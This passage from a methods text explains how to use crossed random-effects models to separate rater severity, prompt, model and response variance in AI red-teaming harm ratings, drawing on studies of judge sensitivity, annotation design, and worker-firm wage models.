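The prompt effect p_k is positive for a prompt that draws harmful responses from AI models in general, and the model effect m_l is positive for an AI model that is more harmful than others across prompts. The *prompt-by-model interaction* (pm)_kl is how much more or less harmful an AI model is on one prompt than those two effects predict. The *response effect* s_klt is how much more or less harmful this response is than the average response the same AI model would give to the same prompt. These four terms add up to the old output effect o_i.

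Prompts, interactions and responses normally get random effects, and the AI models under test usually get fixed effects.

### The replication each term needs

Suppose the output variance of 1.25 from the earlier example consists of 0.50 for prompts, 0.30 for AI models, 0.25 for their interaction and 0.20 for responses. How much of this an analyst can recover depends on the design, even when several raters judge every response:

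| Design | What the analyst can estimate |
|---|---|
| One AI model, one response per prompt | One variance of 0.95 for prompts, interaction and responses together; the model effect disappears into the intercept |
| Several AI models, one response from each per prompt | 0.50 for prompts, 0.30 for AI models, 0.45 for interaction and responses together |
| Several AI models, several responses from each per prompt | All four variances |

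In their second phase, Ford and colleagues collected one response to each prompt from each of four AI models. The data therefore cannot show whether a model that did unusually badly on a prompt would do so again. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how much rewording a question changes a model's answers, also lacks repeated runs. Its estimate of the rewording effect includes run-to-run variation, so the paper treats it as an upper bound.

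At least some responses also need several raters. With one rating per response, the response effect can't be separated from moment-to-moment noise in the rater's judgment, so the model has to leave it out. As with any variation omitted from a yes/no model, this shrinks the estimates of the other effects, by about 3% if the response variance is 0.20 and by about a third if it is 4.

### Repeated responses to one prompt

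Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to each of four fairly small open models 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are). A language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across all 20 responses, and 13% to 24% did across the five responses at the highest temperature.

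The judge caused some of these conflicts. At temperature zero, where a model's answers should hardly vary, one model still had conflicting labels on 81 prompts, and Larsen attributes at least 9 of them to judge noise alone. A second model had conflicting labels on 27% of prompts with one judge and 32% with a different one. Rating each response several times would have made it possible to estimate how much of the variation came from the judge.

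Instability also varied by topic. Of 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label. The figure was 22% for hacking and zero for the 15 prompts about self-harm. The models complied with 46% of the copyright requests, so many of these prompts were probably close to the boundary between labels, where a small change in the response can change the label. The differences in instability therefore don't necessarily mean that response variance differs between topics.

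Response variance is itself a risk when an attacker can try again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) collected 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful queries. The number of queries with at least one harmful response rose by a factor of 6 to 60, depending on the model. One Llama model was harmful on fewer queries than a Qwen model at first, but the ranking reversed after 1,000 responses per query. Such counts need an extremely accurate judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of queries with only harmless responses would appear to have a harmful one.

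Repeated responses help less for estimating an average rate. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between two runs on the same programming task. The correlation is the share of the score variance that comes from stable differences between tasks, and repetition cannot reduce that part of the variance. Unlimited repetition would therefore lower the variance of a model's average score by only 5% at a correlation of 0.95, and by 41% at 0.59. Where prompts differ as consistently as these tasks, spending on more prompts improves the estimate of the average more than spending on more responses.

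### Interactions and the residual

Suppose AI model A scores 3 on a request about weapons and 0 on a request for insults, while AI model B scores 0 and 3. Both AI models average 1.5, and so do both prompts. An analysis with only main effects (separate effects for prompts and AI models, without their interaction) would show no difference between the AI models or between the prompts, and would assign all the variance to the residual. But that variance may not be noise, because repeating the test could produce the same four scores every time.

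*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a real case of scores moving in opposite directions. Gringras tested six AI models on safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that manage how a model works on a task. One benchmark measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A scaffold that splits each question into parts and then combines the answers lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same questions. Averaged over the six AI models, the score was 33.8% without a scaffold and 34.5% over all four set-ups, so the average did not show these shifts. This interaction is between AI model and scaffold, but averaging can hide a prompt-by-model interaction in the same way.

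Interactions are also hard to estimate precisely. With six AI models and four benchmarks, Gringras obtained a generalizability coefficient of 0.25 for an overall safety score, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. This interval is too wide to tell whether the score is useless or quite good for ranking AI models.

A large residual in a crossed model can contain more than random variation. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) analyzed 12,933 answers about 20 brands, from three AI providers, to 15 prompts in eight languages. A classifier scored each answer as negative, neutral or positive, and a crossed model without interactions divided the variance between brand, language, provider, prompt and a residual. Language accounted for 26.5% of the variance and the residual for 69.3%. Żatuchin warns that the residual includes interactions and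 other structure the model leaves out, as well as the randomness of AI answers. Twelve of the prompts were asked only once for each combination of brand, language and provider, so for those prompts repeat noise cannot be separated from the highest-order interaction.

When Żatuchin removed the English answers, the language share fell to 5.1% and the residual share rose to 91.3%. But the residual variance itself fell by 54%, even though only an eighth of the answers were in English, so the noise was not equally strong in every language. Of the English answers, 36% were scored as negative, compared with 0.7% of the answers in other languages. A language effect moves every English score by the same amount, so it cannot explain why some English answers were negative and most were neutral. That difference could come from the brand, the prompt or chance, all of which are part of the residual.

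The scores also depend on the classifier. Of the eight languages, only English was in its sentiment training data, so it is unclear whether the English answers were more negative or the classifier was more likely to label English text negative. A red-teaming project with a separate group of raters for each language would face the same ambiguity, because any difference between languages could come from the outputs or the raters.

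### NIST AI 800-3 and the population of prompts

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, uses GLMMs to analyse 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. It distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all the similar questions the benchmark might have included.

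Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different margins of error. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, the usual standard error of a simple average is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. The GLMM gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions about the data.

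A red team has to make the same choice. If it sends the same 500 prompts to each new version as a regression test, its conclusions only need to cover those prompts. To claim that one AI model is safer than another, the team has to generalize to prompts nobody has written yet, and it is harder to say which population the existing prompts represent. Attackers keep the prompts that work, so a collection built against last year's model is hardly a random sample of the attacks a new model will face.

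The GLMM also divides the variance into a between-question part and a within-question part, which reflects inconsistent answers to the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more between questions.

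For harm, the same contrast could matter more than the average. Suppose one AI model always gives a harmful response to 5% of prompts and never to the rest, while another gives a harmful response to any prompt 5% of the time. Both have an attack success rate of 5%. If an attacker tries each prompt ten times, the first model still gives harmful responses to only 5% of prompts, but the second gives at least one harmful response to about 40% of them.

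Harm ratings depend on who gives them, unlike scores on the NIST benchmarks, which have set answers. With human raters, the variation within a prompt therefore includes rater severity and raters' reactions to particular outputs, as well as the AI model's inconsistency. If the result is meant to hold for other raters, more prompts and responses cannot make up for a small panel. For example, if rater severity has a variance of 1 on the log-odds scale, the average severity of 12 raters has a standard deviation of 0.29, however many outputs they judge.

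### The conversation before the judged turn

In research on harm ratings, "context" can mean the conversation that led up to a response or the conditions in which a person judges the response. The conversation belongs with the output effect because it is part of what raters judge.

The conversation before a prompt can affect an output's score by changing what the AI model writes. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers given after a full conversation with answers to the last message alone, and 44.7% differed materially (95% interval 34% to 56%). In 14.4% of cases, the difference involved asking for clarification or refusing. Sending only an attacker's last message to a second AI model is therefore a poor way to compare the two models.

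The conversation can also affect a score by changing how people read the same words. *Toxicity Detection* (2020) showed 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two separate groups, one of which also saw the preceding comment and the discussion's title. Only 5% of the labels changed, mostly from non-toxic to toxic, according to *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021). In that paper's own experiment, most changes were from toxic to non-toxic, and *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) also found that when context made a difference, it usually made a post seem less toxic. Because changes in opposite directions can cancel out, a single fixed effect for "context shown" could be close to zero even if context changed many individual ratings. An analyst can allow for this by letting the effect of context vary randomly between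 outputs.

The effect of context is easier to detect when researchers design contexts to change the judgment. *CASE-Bench* found that context significantly influenced human safety judgments (p < 0.0001). It pairs each of 450 queries with one context that makes the request safe and one that makes it unsafe, and about 21 people judged each combination, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page.

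Features such as conversation length and attack type usually enter the model as fixed effects. If raters judge several turns of one conversation, the conversation also needs a random effect, because those ratings share its history. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a study of users who clarify what they want, predicts the safety of a conversation from the safety of the first response, the number of benign clarifications and the number of turns, with a random effect for each of 14 groups. Safety rose by 0.35 points per benign clarification and by 0.08 per turn. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found the opposite trend, with safety declining as an adversarial user persisted. A length effect estimated on one kind of conversation is therefore weak evidence about another. The paper does not attribute the decline to length itself, because the number of turns,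 the user's accumulated messages and the AI model's earlier replies all change together.

When a team compares AI models, adjusting for earlier disclosures removes part of the difference it wants to measure. Suppose AI model A reveals half of a dangerous recipe in its second reply and the rest in its third, while B refuses throughout. If the analyst compares the third replies and includes "has already disclosed something" as a fixed effect, the AI model effect shrinks, because the earlier disclosure was A's own failure. The adjustment does make sense for studying how disclosures build up.

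In live attacks, attackers adapt to the replies they get. In the Anthropic data, no two AI models received the same conversation, so conversations are nested within AI models and the analyst cannot separate a conversation's effect from its interaction with the AI model. Replaying fixed messages to every AI model restores the crossing, but a replayed message may make no sense after a different reply.

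### The conditions of judging

The same output can receive different ratings depending on its place in the queue, the output before it, the rater's tiredness and the wording of the instructions. The table shows one reasonable way to include each of these in the model.

| Influence | How it enters the model | What has to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the queue | Fixed effect, plus a random slope if some raters tire faster | Each output's position, between raters |
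| Preceding output | Fixed effect of its harmfulness | The output that comes before each one |
| Session | Random effect, nested within the rater | Each rater works in several sessions |
| Instructions | Fixed effect for a few versions; random effect for a sample of possible wordings | Different versions for the same outputs |

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether one rating influences the next. In their largest data set, at least 15 people scored each of 12 batches of 100 translations, and everyone working on a batch saw it in the same order. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. When the researchers averaged the scores of 15 people, the gap was still 0.12.

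Averaging removed so little of the gap because every rater saw the outputs in the same order. If output 7 always follows output 6, each of its ratings includes both its own effect and the effect of following output 6. An analyst could add any amount to one effect and subtract it from the other without changing any prediction, so adding raters cannot separate them. If each rater gets a different random order, the order effect varies between ratings of the same output, and averaging reduces it. For an order effect with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 15 raters leaves the standard deviation at 0.1 under a fixed order but reduces it to about 0.03 under separate orders. Mathur and colleagues recommend separate orders for this reason.

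The same pattern did not appear in every task. In two tasks with yes/no answers, people were less likely to repeat the answer they had just given, and ratings of emotion in headlines showed no clear effect once the researchers excluded poor workers. So it is hard to predict whether a shocking output would make the next one seem milder or worse. Among good workers in the translation task, the influence of the preceding score fell by about two thirds between the first and last thirds of a batch, which suggests that a practice round would help.

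Giving each rater a different random order turns a shared bias into disagreement between raters. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. Each annotator had a different order, and the paper suggests that this may explain some of their disagreement. Including the preceding output in the model can account for part of this variation, provided the model also includes rater severity. Otherwise a harsh rater's string of high scores would look like one score influencing the next.

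The same person's ratings can also vary between sessions. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, modelled how often four annotators departed from the consensus label when judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 between texts, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between trials, their term for repeated rounds of labelling. The annotator figure is very rough because there were only four annotators. To separate a rater's lasting habits from variation between sessions, a team needs the same people to rate on several occasions.

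Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence on the design of the rating task in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task that asked whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Every version used the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets, and three people judged each tweet in each version, for a total of 44,900 annotations.

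| Version | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

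When people went through all their tweets twice, they applied each label more often on the first pass than on the second. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second pass. They also cite an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

Asking people to reflect before they rate can have a similar effect. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people completed a step designed to draw on their lived experience and 44 did not. The average harm rating was higher with the step (3.12 versus 2.78, p = 0.029), and ratings of the same item varied more.

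Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 versions of the task, three times each. They fitted a crossed model to the percentage of tweets labelled as hate speech, with random effects for AI model, version and their interaction. The standard deviation was 0.4 percentage points for repeated runs, 5.7 for the version (including its interaction with the AI model) and 6.9 for the choice of AI model. Across Kern and colleagues' five versions, the human percentages had a standard deviation of 2.7 points for hate speech and 3.3 for offensive language. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6 points but raised the AI share by 2.7, so a pilot with an automated judge cannot replace one with people.

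Small changes in the wording of an automated judge's instructions can change its ratings. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge 12 versions of its instructions, and DeepSeek V3's measured harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the tested models, most of the variation came from rephrasing otherwise equivalent instructions.

Collecting more ratings under one version of the instructions does not reduce this uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that the effects of fixed design choices average out only across designs. Similarly, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* notes that agreement between repeated runs of an AI rater applies only to that AI model with those instructions. A safety team could randomly assign half its raters to each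 of two defensible versions of the instructions and report both rates. Because each rater would see only one version, as in Kern and colleagues' experiment, this would measure the average shift but not whether some raters react to the wording more than others. Measuring that would require the same people to work under both versions, and what they learned from one might affect their ratings under the other.

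## How much overlap between raters the separation needs

To separate a rater's severity from an output's harmfulness, an analyst has to compare ratings that share a rater or an output. Comparing one rater's scores for two outputs holds severity constant, while comparing two raters' scores for the same output holds harmfulness constant. The kind of overlap a team needs depends on whether it wants to estimate the variance components, the difference in severity between two particular raters, or the difference in harmfulness between two batches of outputs.

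### Pairs that share a rater and pairs that share an output

The covariance of two ratings measures how far they rise and fall together. On the latent scale, when rater j judges outputs i and k, it is:

Cov(r_j + o_i + e_ij, r_j + o_k + e_kj) = Var(r_j) = σ_r²

The two ratings share only the rater's severity, and the model treats all the other terms as independent, so only severity contributes to their covariance. By the same argument, two raters' ratings of one output have a covariance of σ_o², and two ratings that share neither a rater nor an output have a covariance of zero.

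Suppose the variances are 0.7 for raters, 0.8 for outputs and 1 for the residual, which makes 2.5 in total.

| What two ratings have in common | Covariance | Half the average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rater | 0.7 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 |
| Only the output | 0.8 | 0.7 + 1 = 1.7 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.7 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.5 |

With numerical ratings, an analyst can calculate the last column from the data and use it to find the three variances. The rater variance is 2.5 − 1.8 = 0.7, the output variance is 2.5 − 1.7 = 0.8, and the residual variance is 1.8 + 1.7 − 2.5 = 1. Gao and Owen (2016), in *Efficient moment calculations for variance components in large unbalanced crossed random effects*, build an estimator on squared differences like these. It works for any pattern of ratings in which at least one rater judged several outputs, at least one output had several raters, and no rater or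 output accounts for more than half the data. The random effects need not be normally distributed, but the method assumes that whether a rating is missing does not depend on what the rating would have been.

Yes/no labels carry the same information in a weaker form. Suppose raters flag half of all outputs in a probit model with these variances. Two ratings that share neither a rater nor an output are both flags 25% of the time, compared with 29.5% if they share a rater and 30.2% if they share an output. The model estimates the variances from these small excesses over 25%, so the data must include many pairs of both kinds.

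Formally, the separation needs very little overlap. If rater A judges outputs 1 and 2 and rater B judges output 1, the three ratings include one pair that shares only a rater and one that shares only an output. The variances are then *identified*, meaning that enough data with the same structure would determine them, although three ratings are too few.

A large number of pairs can make the rater variance seem more precisely estimated than it is. In Ford and colleagues' second phase, 12 raters and 2,904 outputs give about 50 million pairs of ratings by the same rater on different outputs, but these pairs reflect only 12 rater severities. If severities are normally distributed, a variance estimated from 12 raters has a standard error of about 41% of its own size, however many outputs they judge. Unequal workloads increase the error. By Gao and Owen's large-sample formula, 100 raters of whom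 ten do half the work give about the same precision as 36 raters with equal workloads.

### What each design identifies

| Design | Variance components | Differences between raters | Differences between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater judges every output | All | All | Yes |
| Raters judge overlapping subsets | All | All, if chains of shared outputs link the raters | Yes, on the same condition |
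| Separate teams judge separate batches | All, from comparisons within teams | Only within a team | Only with random allocation or a similar assumption |
| One rater per output, several outputs per rater | Rater variance; output variance merges with the residual | Only if raters received comparable outputs | Only if the batches had comparable raters |
| One output per rater, several raters per output | Output variance; rater variance merges with the residual | None | Only if the batches had comparable raters |

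Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give a general rule that covers all five rows. To separate two sources of variance, the data must contain pairs of ratings that share one source without always sharing the other. Full crossing meets this condition but is not necessary for it.

When each output has only one rater, the output effect and the residual always occur together, so the analyst can estimate only the sum of their variances, 1.8 in the example. A probit model without an output term fixes this sum at 1, so the estimated rater variance becomes 0.7 / 1.8 = 0.39. The rater's share of the total variance is still correct at 28%, but the analyst cannot tell how much of the other 72% reflects real differences between outputs.

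The rater variance in this design also includes anything that a rater's outputs have in common. If one rater gets all the weapons requests and another gets all the requests for insults, differences between the topics look like differences in rater severity. The same problem arises when attackers rate only their own attacks.

When each rater judges only one output, rater severity merges with the residual. Their variances sum to 1.7, which a probit model without a rater term rescales to 1, so the estimated output variance is 0.8 / 1.7 = 0.47. This design suits a team that only wants to rank outputs and can recruit a new random group of raters for each one, because severity then averages out like other noise. It cannot show whether a few harsh raters cause most of the flags.

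A study can estimate all three variances even if its rating teams share no outputs. Suppose 30 teams of two raters each judge their own batch of 50 outputs. Because both raters in a team judge the same outputs, the gap between their averages depends on their severities and a little noise, but not on how harmful the batch is. Thirty gaps are enough to estimate a rater variance of 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.19. However, this estimate covers only the variance within teams. If one contractor hires strict raters and another hires lenient ones, the estimate leaves out the difference between the contractors.

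A model that ignores the batches can get the variances wrong. In a data set with many batches, nearly all pairs of ratings that share neither rater nor output come from different batches. If the batches differ with a variance of 0.3, half the average squared difference for these pairs is 2.8 instead of 2.5. The subtraction then gives 1.0 for raters, 1.1 for outputs and 0.7 for the residual. Adding a random effect for the batch can avoid this error. The model estimates this effect from pairs in the same batch that share neither rater nor output. The batch variance remains ambiguous, since a batch may have high scores because of its outputs or its team. A phase of data collection, such as those in the DICES project, is a batch if its raters and conversations appear in no other phase.

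### Connected designs

In a *connected design*, a chain of shared outputs links any two raters. Raters A and C may have no outputs in common, but if both share some with B, the analyst can estimate the difference between A and C by adding the difference between A and B to the difference between B and C.

Suppose we make rater A one point harsher without changing any predicted rating. Every output that A judged must then become one point less harmful, everyone else who judged those outputs must become one point harsher, and so on along the chain. In a connected design, the change reaches every rater and every output, so the differences between raters stay the same. If the chain stops at the edge of a team, the whole team becomes one point harsher relative to other teams, and its outputs become one point less harmful relative to theirs, but the predictions don't change. Adding more ratings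 within the teams cannot rule out this shift, however many are added.

A team can easily check whether its raters are connected by starting with one rater, adding every output that rater judged, then adding every other rater of those outputs, and repeating until nothing new appears. Any rater left out belongs to a separate part of the data. According to *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026), Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz proposed this procedure in 2002 for linking firms through the workers they have employed. A team should run the check early. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, a note on rating examinations, recommends starting the analysis when the first ratings come in, while there is still time to change the assignments.

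A connected design can still be nearly useless for comparing individual raters, because uncertainty accumulates along the chain of shared samples that links them. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, a study of how people rate dance music, arranged 99 raters in a ring. Each rater judged four samples, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next. If a red team used this plan for harm ratings and the residual variance were 1, the estimated difference in severity between neighbours would have a standard error of about 1.0. For raters on opposite sides of the ring, the standard error would be about 5.0, roughly six times the standard deviation of severity in the example.

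The same number of ratings can give a much smaller standard error. If all 99 raters judged the same two outputs, and each also judged two that nobody else saw, the standard error would be 1.0 for every pair of raters. If each rater instead shared one output with each of four randomly chosen raters, the standard error would be about 1.2 for most pairs, and every output would still have two ratings.

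*Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) compared such plans for examinations. When only some examinees had two or more raters, standard errors were smallest if all the raters scored one common linking set. They were smaller still when every examinee had two raters. So if a team can collect only one rating for most outputs, it should also have every rater judge the same small set. That set should cover the kinds of harm in the full data, because a rater's severity on four insults is weak evidence of their severity on weapons requests.

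Estimating variance components requires less overlap. In a dissertation on incomplete rating designs, Chiu (1999) found that the amount and pattern of missing scores affected the standard errors of variance components more than their accuracy, provided the scores were missing completely at random. But precision can be poor even in a connected design. Hardy and colleagues studied a leaderboard with 54 AI models, nine benchmarks and 13 scaffolds. Nine of the models appear on every benchmark, and two scaffolds together link all nine benchmarks, but most scaffolds appear on only one. When they removed one benchmark-scaffold combination at a time, the share of variance due to scaffolds ranged from 0.8% to 3.7%. The share due to tasks varied much less in proportion, from 28% to 37%.

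Adding a third factor, such as the AI model, makes connection harder to check. *Conjugate gradient methods for high-dimensional GLMMs* (2024) gives an example with three factors in which every pair of factors is connected but the differences still have no unique solution. Applied to red teaming, it looks like this:

| Rating | Rater | Prompt | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | Y |
| 2 | B | 2 | Y |
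| 3 | B | 1 | X |

Making rater A one point harsher raises only the first rating, making prompt 2 one point worse raises only the second, and making AI model X one point worse raises only the third. If all three changes happen together and the intercept drops by one point, every prediction stays the same. An analyst who checks only that raters share prompts, raters share models and prompts share models would miss this.

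### Two teams with separate batches

Suppose two teams of two raters each judge a batch of 50 outputs. Both members of a team score every output in their own batch, and nobody sees the other batch. The first batch scores one point higher on average. A linear crossed model with the variances above divides this gap according to how much each source usually makes a batch average vary:

| Source | Variance of a batch average | Share |
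|---|---|---|
| Rater severity | 0.7 / 2 = 0.35 | 93% |
| Outputs | 0.8 / 50 = 0.016 | 4% |
| Residual | 1 / 100 = 0.01 | 3% |

The model therefore attributes 0.93 points of the gap to rater severity and only 0.04 to a difference in harm. This split is sound if the outputs in both batches are random draws from one population. Two raters can easily both be harsh, but 50 randomly chosen outputs are very unlikely to be a full point more harmful on average than another 50.

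The result is badly wrong if the first batch came from better attackers or a less safe AI model. If the teams are equally severe, the whole gap is real, and the adjustment for severity removes almost all of it. The error grows with more outputs, and with 500 in each batch, the random-effects model attributes 99% of the gap to the raters. Even with 20 raters in each team and 50 outputs, it attributes 67% to them.

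Adding a fixed effect for the batch reverses the conclusion drawn from the same ratings, because the model then assigns the entire gap to the batch and none of it to the raters. The model without this effect assumes that both batches came from the same population of outputs, while the model with it assumes that both teams came from the same population of raters, and the data contain no evidence about which assumption is right.

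Random allocation can justify either assumption. If the company randomly splits 100 outputs into two batches, the batches should have nearly the same average harm, and the gap is a good estimate of the difference in severity between the teams, with a standard error of about 0.23. If the company instead randomly splits the four raters into two teams, the gap is an unbiased estimate of the difference in harm. But two raters per team are too few to balance severity, so the standard error is about 0.87, nearly as large as the gap itself.

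When the two batches come from two AI models, shuffling the outputs would destroy the comparison the company wants to make, so only the raters can be assigned at random. *ExAtlas* (2026), which tests two methods of generating suggestions for social science experiments, randomly assigned three of its six raters to each method. The paper warns that differences between the methods may partly reflect rater leniency. If rater severity had a variance of 0.7 in that study, the difference in average severity between two random groups of three would have a standard deviation of 0.68.

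Without random allocation, the analyst has to choose an assumption. The manuals for the Rasch software Facets list several. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* considers examinees who each performed only one of five tasks. The analyst can declare all the tasks equally difficult, declare the groups of examinees equally able because they received their tasks at random, or have experts pick a standard examinee from each group and fix those examinees' measures. Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* calls the assumption of equal groups "random equivalence". For harm ratings, the analyst can similarly declare the teams equally severe, declare the batches equally harmful, or have policy experts choose one output from each batch that they consider equally bad. In Rasch software, the analyst has to state the choice. Fitting a crossed random-effects model without a batch term is very close to declaring the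 batches equally harmful, but the analyst may never notice making that assumption.

Animal breeders face the same difficulty, because a cow's records depend on both her genes and her herd's environment, just as a score depends on both the output and the team. *Connectedness among herds of beef cattle bred under natural service* explains that disconnected records give unbiased predictions of breeding value if the original animals were distributed at random across herds. If herds differed genetically from the start, the predictions understate the genetic differences between animals in different herds. The model above would likewise understate the difference between the two batches of attacks.

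If all four raters judged a set of linking outputs, their ratings would provide direct evidence about the teams' severity. But a model without a batch term also assumes that the batches are equally harmful, so its severity estimates would depend on both the evidence and that assumption. The table shows the expected results if the first batch is one point more harmful and the teams are equally severe.

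| Linking outputs | Share of the gap wrongly assigned to raters, without a batch term | Standard error of the difference between batches, with a batch term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 50 | 27% | 0.27 |

Ten shared outputs are enough to show with reasonable precision that the teams are about equally severe, but the model without a batch term still attributes most of the gap to the teams. With a batch term, the expected share wrongly attributed to raters is zero. Researchers who suspect that their batches differ therefore need both the shared outputs and the batch term.

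*On the ability of the LR method to detect bias*, a simulation of cattle breeding, shows a similar pattern. Two herds had true environmental effects of 2 and 1 relative to a third, and the herds also differed genetically. With weak links between the herds, the average estimates were 3.41 and 1.64. With strong links, they were 2.51 and 1.25, closer to the true values but still too high.

An automated judge that scores every output would also connect the two batches, and far more cheaply. But the comparison would depend on the judge being equally severe on both AI models' outputs, which it would not be if its false alarm rates were unequal, as in the earlier example from Stanford AIMS Lab.

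### Worker and firm effects on wages

Economists have studied the same problem on a much larger scale. Some firms pay more than others because they pay the same people better or because they employ people who would earn more anywhere. In 1999, John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis introduced a model, now known as AKM, that treats the logarithm of a wage as the sum of a worker effect, a firm effect, the effects of observed characteristics and a random shock. Rating data have the same structure, with outputs in place of workers and raters in place of firms. An output with two raters corresponds to a worker who has changed firms, and an output with one rater to a worker who has stayed at the same firm.

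AKM treats the worker and firm effects as fixed, so it can compare firms only if workers who move between firms link them. Researchers usually keep the largest connected set and drop the rest, typically some small firms and their workers. A safety team that did the same would lose raters who worked on isolated batches.

The original method also uses the variance of the estimated firm effects to measure how much firms differ. Bonhomme and colleagues explain that this overstates the true variance, because estimation errors spread the estimates out. The bias is largest when few workers move between firms, so economists call it *limited-mobility bias*. The same bias would arise in ratings if a large group of raters could be compared only through two outputs that all of them judged. If the true severities had a variance of 0.7 and the residual variance were 1, each rater's severity estimate would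 have an error variance of about 0.5, and the estimates would have a variance of about 1.2. With 50 common outputs, their variance would be 0.72.

The same errors create a spurious negative correlation between the estimated rater and output effects. If a rater's estimated severity is half a point too high, the estimated harm of the outputs that only this rater judged is half a point too low. Harsh raters then appear to have received milder outputs even if the outputs were assigned at random.

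These biases can change a study's conclusions. Bonhomme and colleagues report estimates from five countries in which firm effects accounted for 12% to 24% of the variance in wages before correction and 5% to 17% afterwards. Before correction, the covariance between worker and firm effects was negative in three of the five countries. After correction, it was positive in all five and accounted for 4% to 13% of the variance, meaning that high-wage workers tended to work at high-paying firms.

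Economists have developed several remedies, including a diagnostic plot by Andrews and colleagues. They repeated their analysis with fewer and fewer workers who had changed firms. In their German data, the estimated correlation between worker and firm effects was clearly positive in the full sample but low or negative in the samples with the fewest such workers. A safety team could repeat its own analysis, randomly dropping more of its shared ratings each time. If the estimated spread of severities grows as the overlap shrinks, limited overlap is probably inflating it.

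Other remedies subtract an estimate of the bias, which in the example would reduce 1.2 to about 0.7. A 2008 correction, also by Andrews and colleagues, assumes that the random shocks all have the same variance. Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten dropped this assumption in *Leave-out estimation of variance components* (2018). Dropping it matters for harm ratings because a tired or careless rater adds more noise than an attentive one.

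Another option is to make the effects random, as the crossed model for harm ratings already does. Abowd and McKinney (2023), in *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research*, recommend wider use of such models and argue that good implementations avoid limited-mobility bias. In the harm-rating model, the variance of severity is estimated directly, and shrinkage limits the influence of weak links. Applied to worker-firm data, a random-effects model also gives an estimate for every worker and firm, connected or not.

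For rating data, this last property is convenient but risky. Fixed-effects software has to drop a disconnected team or impose a constraint, which draws attention to the problem. A random-effects model will rank all the raters in one list, even though comparisons between teams rest entirely on the assumption that the teams' severities come from the same distribution. Bayesian priors do not solve this. As Hardy and colleagues point out, priors can stabilize weakly supported estimates, but they don't supply evidence for comparing disconnected parts of the data.

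The usual random-effects model also assumes that a rater's severity is unrelated to how harmful the outputs they rate are. Abowd and McKinney acknowledge that the model cannot directly estimate the covariance between the two sets of effects, which was far from zero in the wage data. It may also differ from zero in red teaming, for example if a company sends its worst outputs to strict policy specialists. The more outputs the specialists share with other raters, the less the results depend on this assumption.

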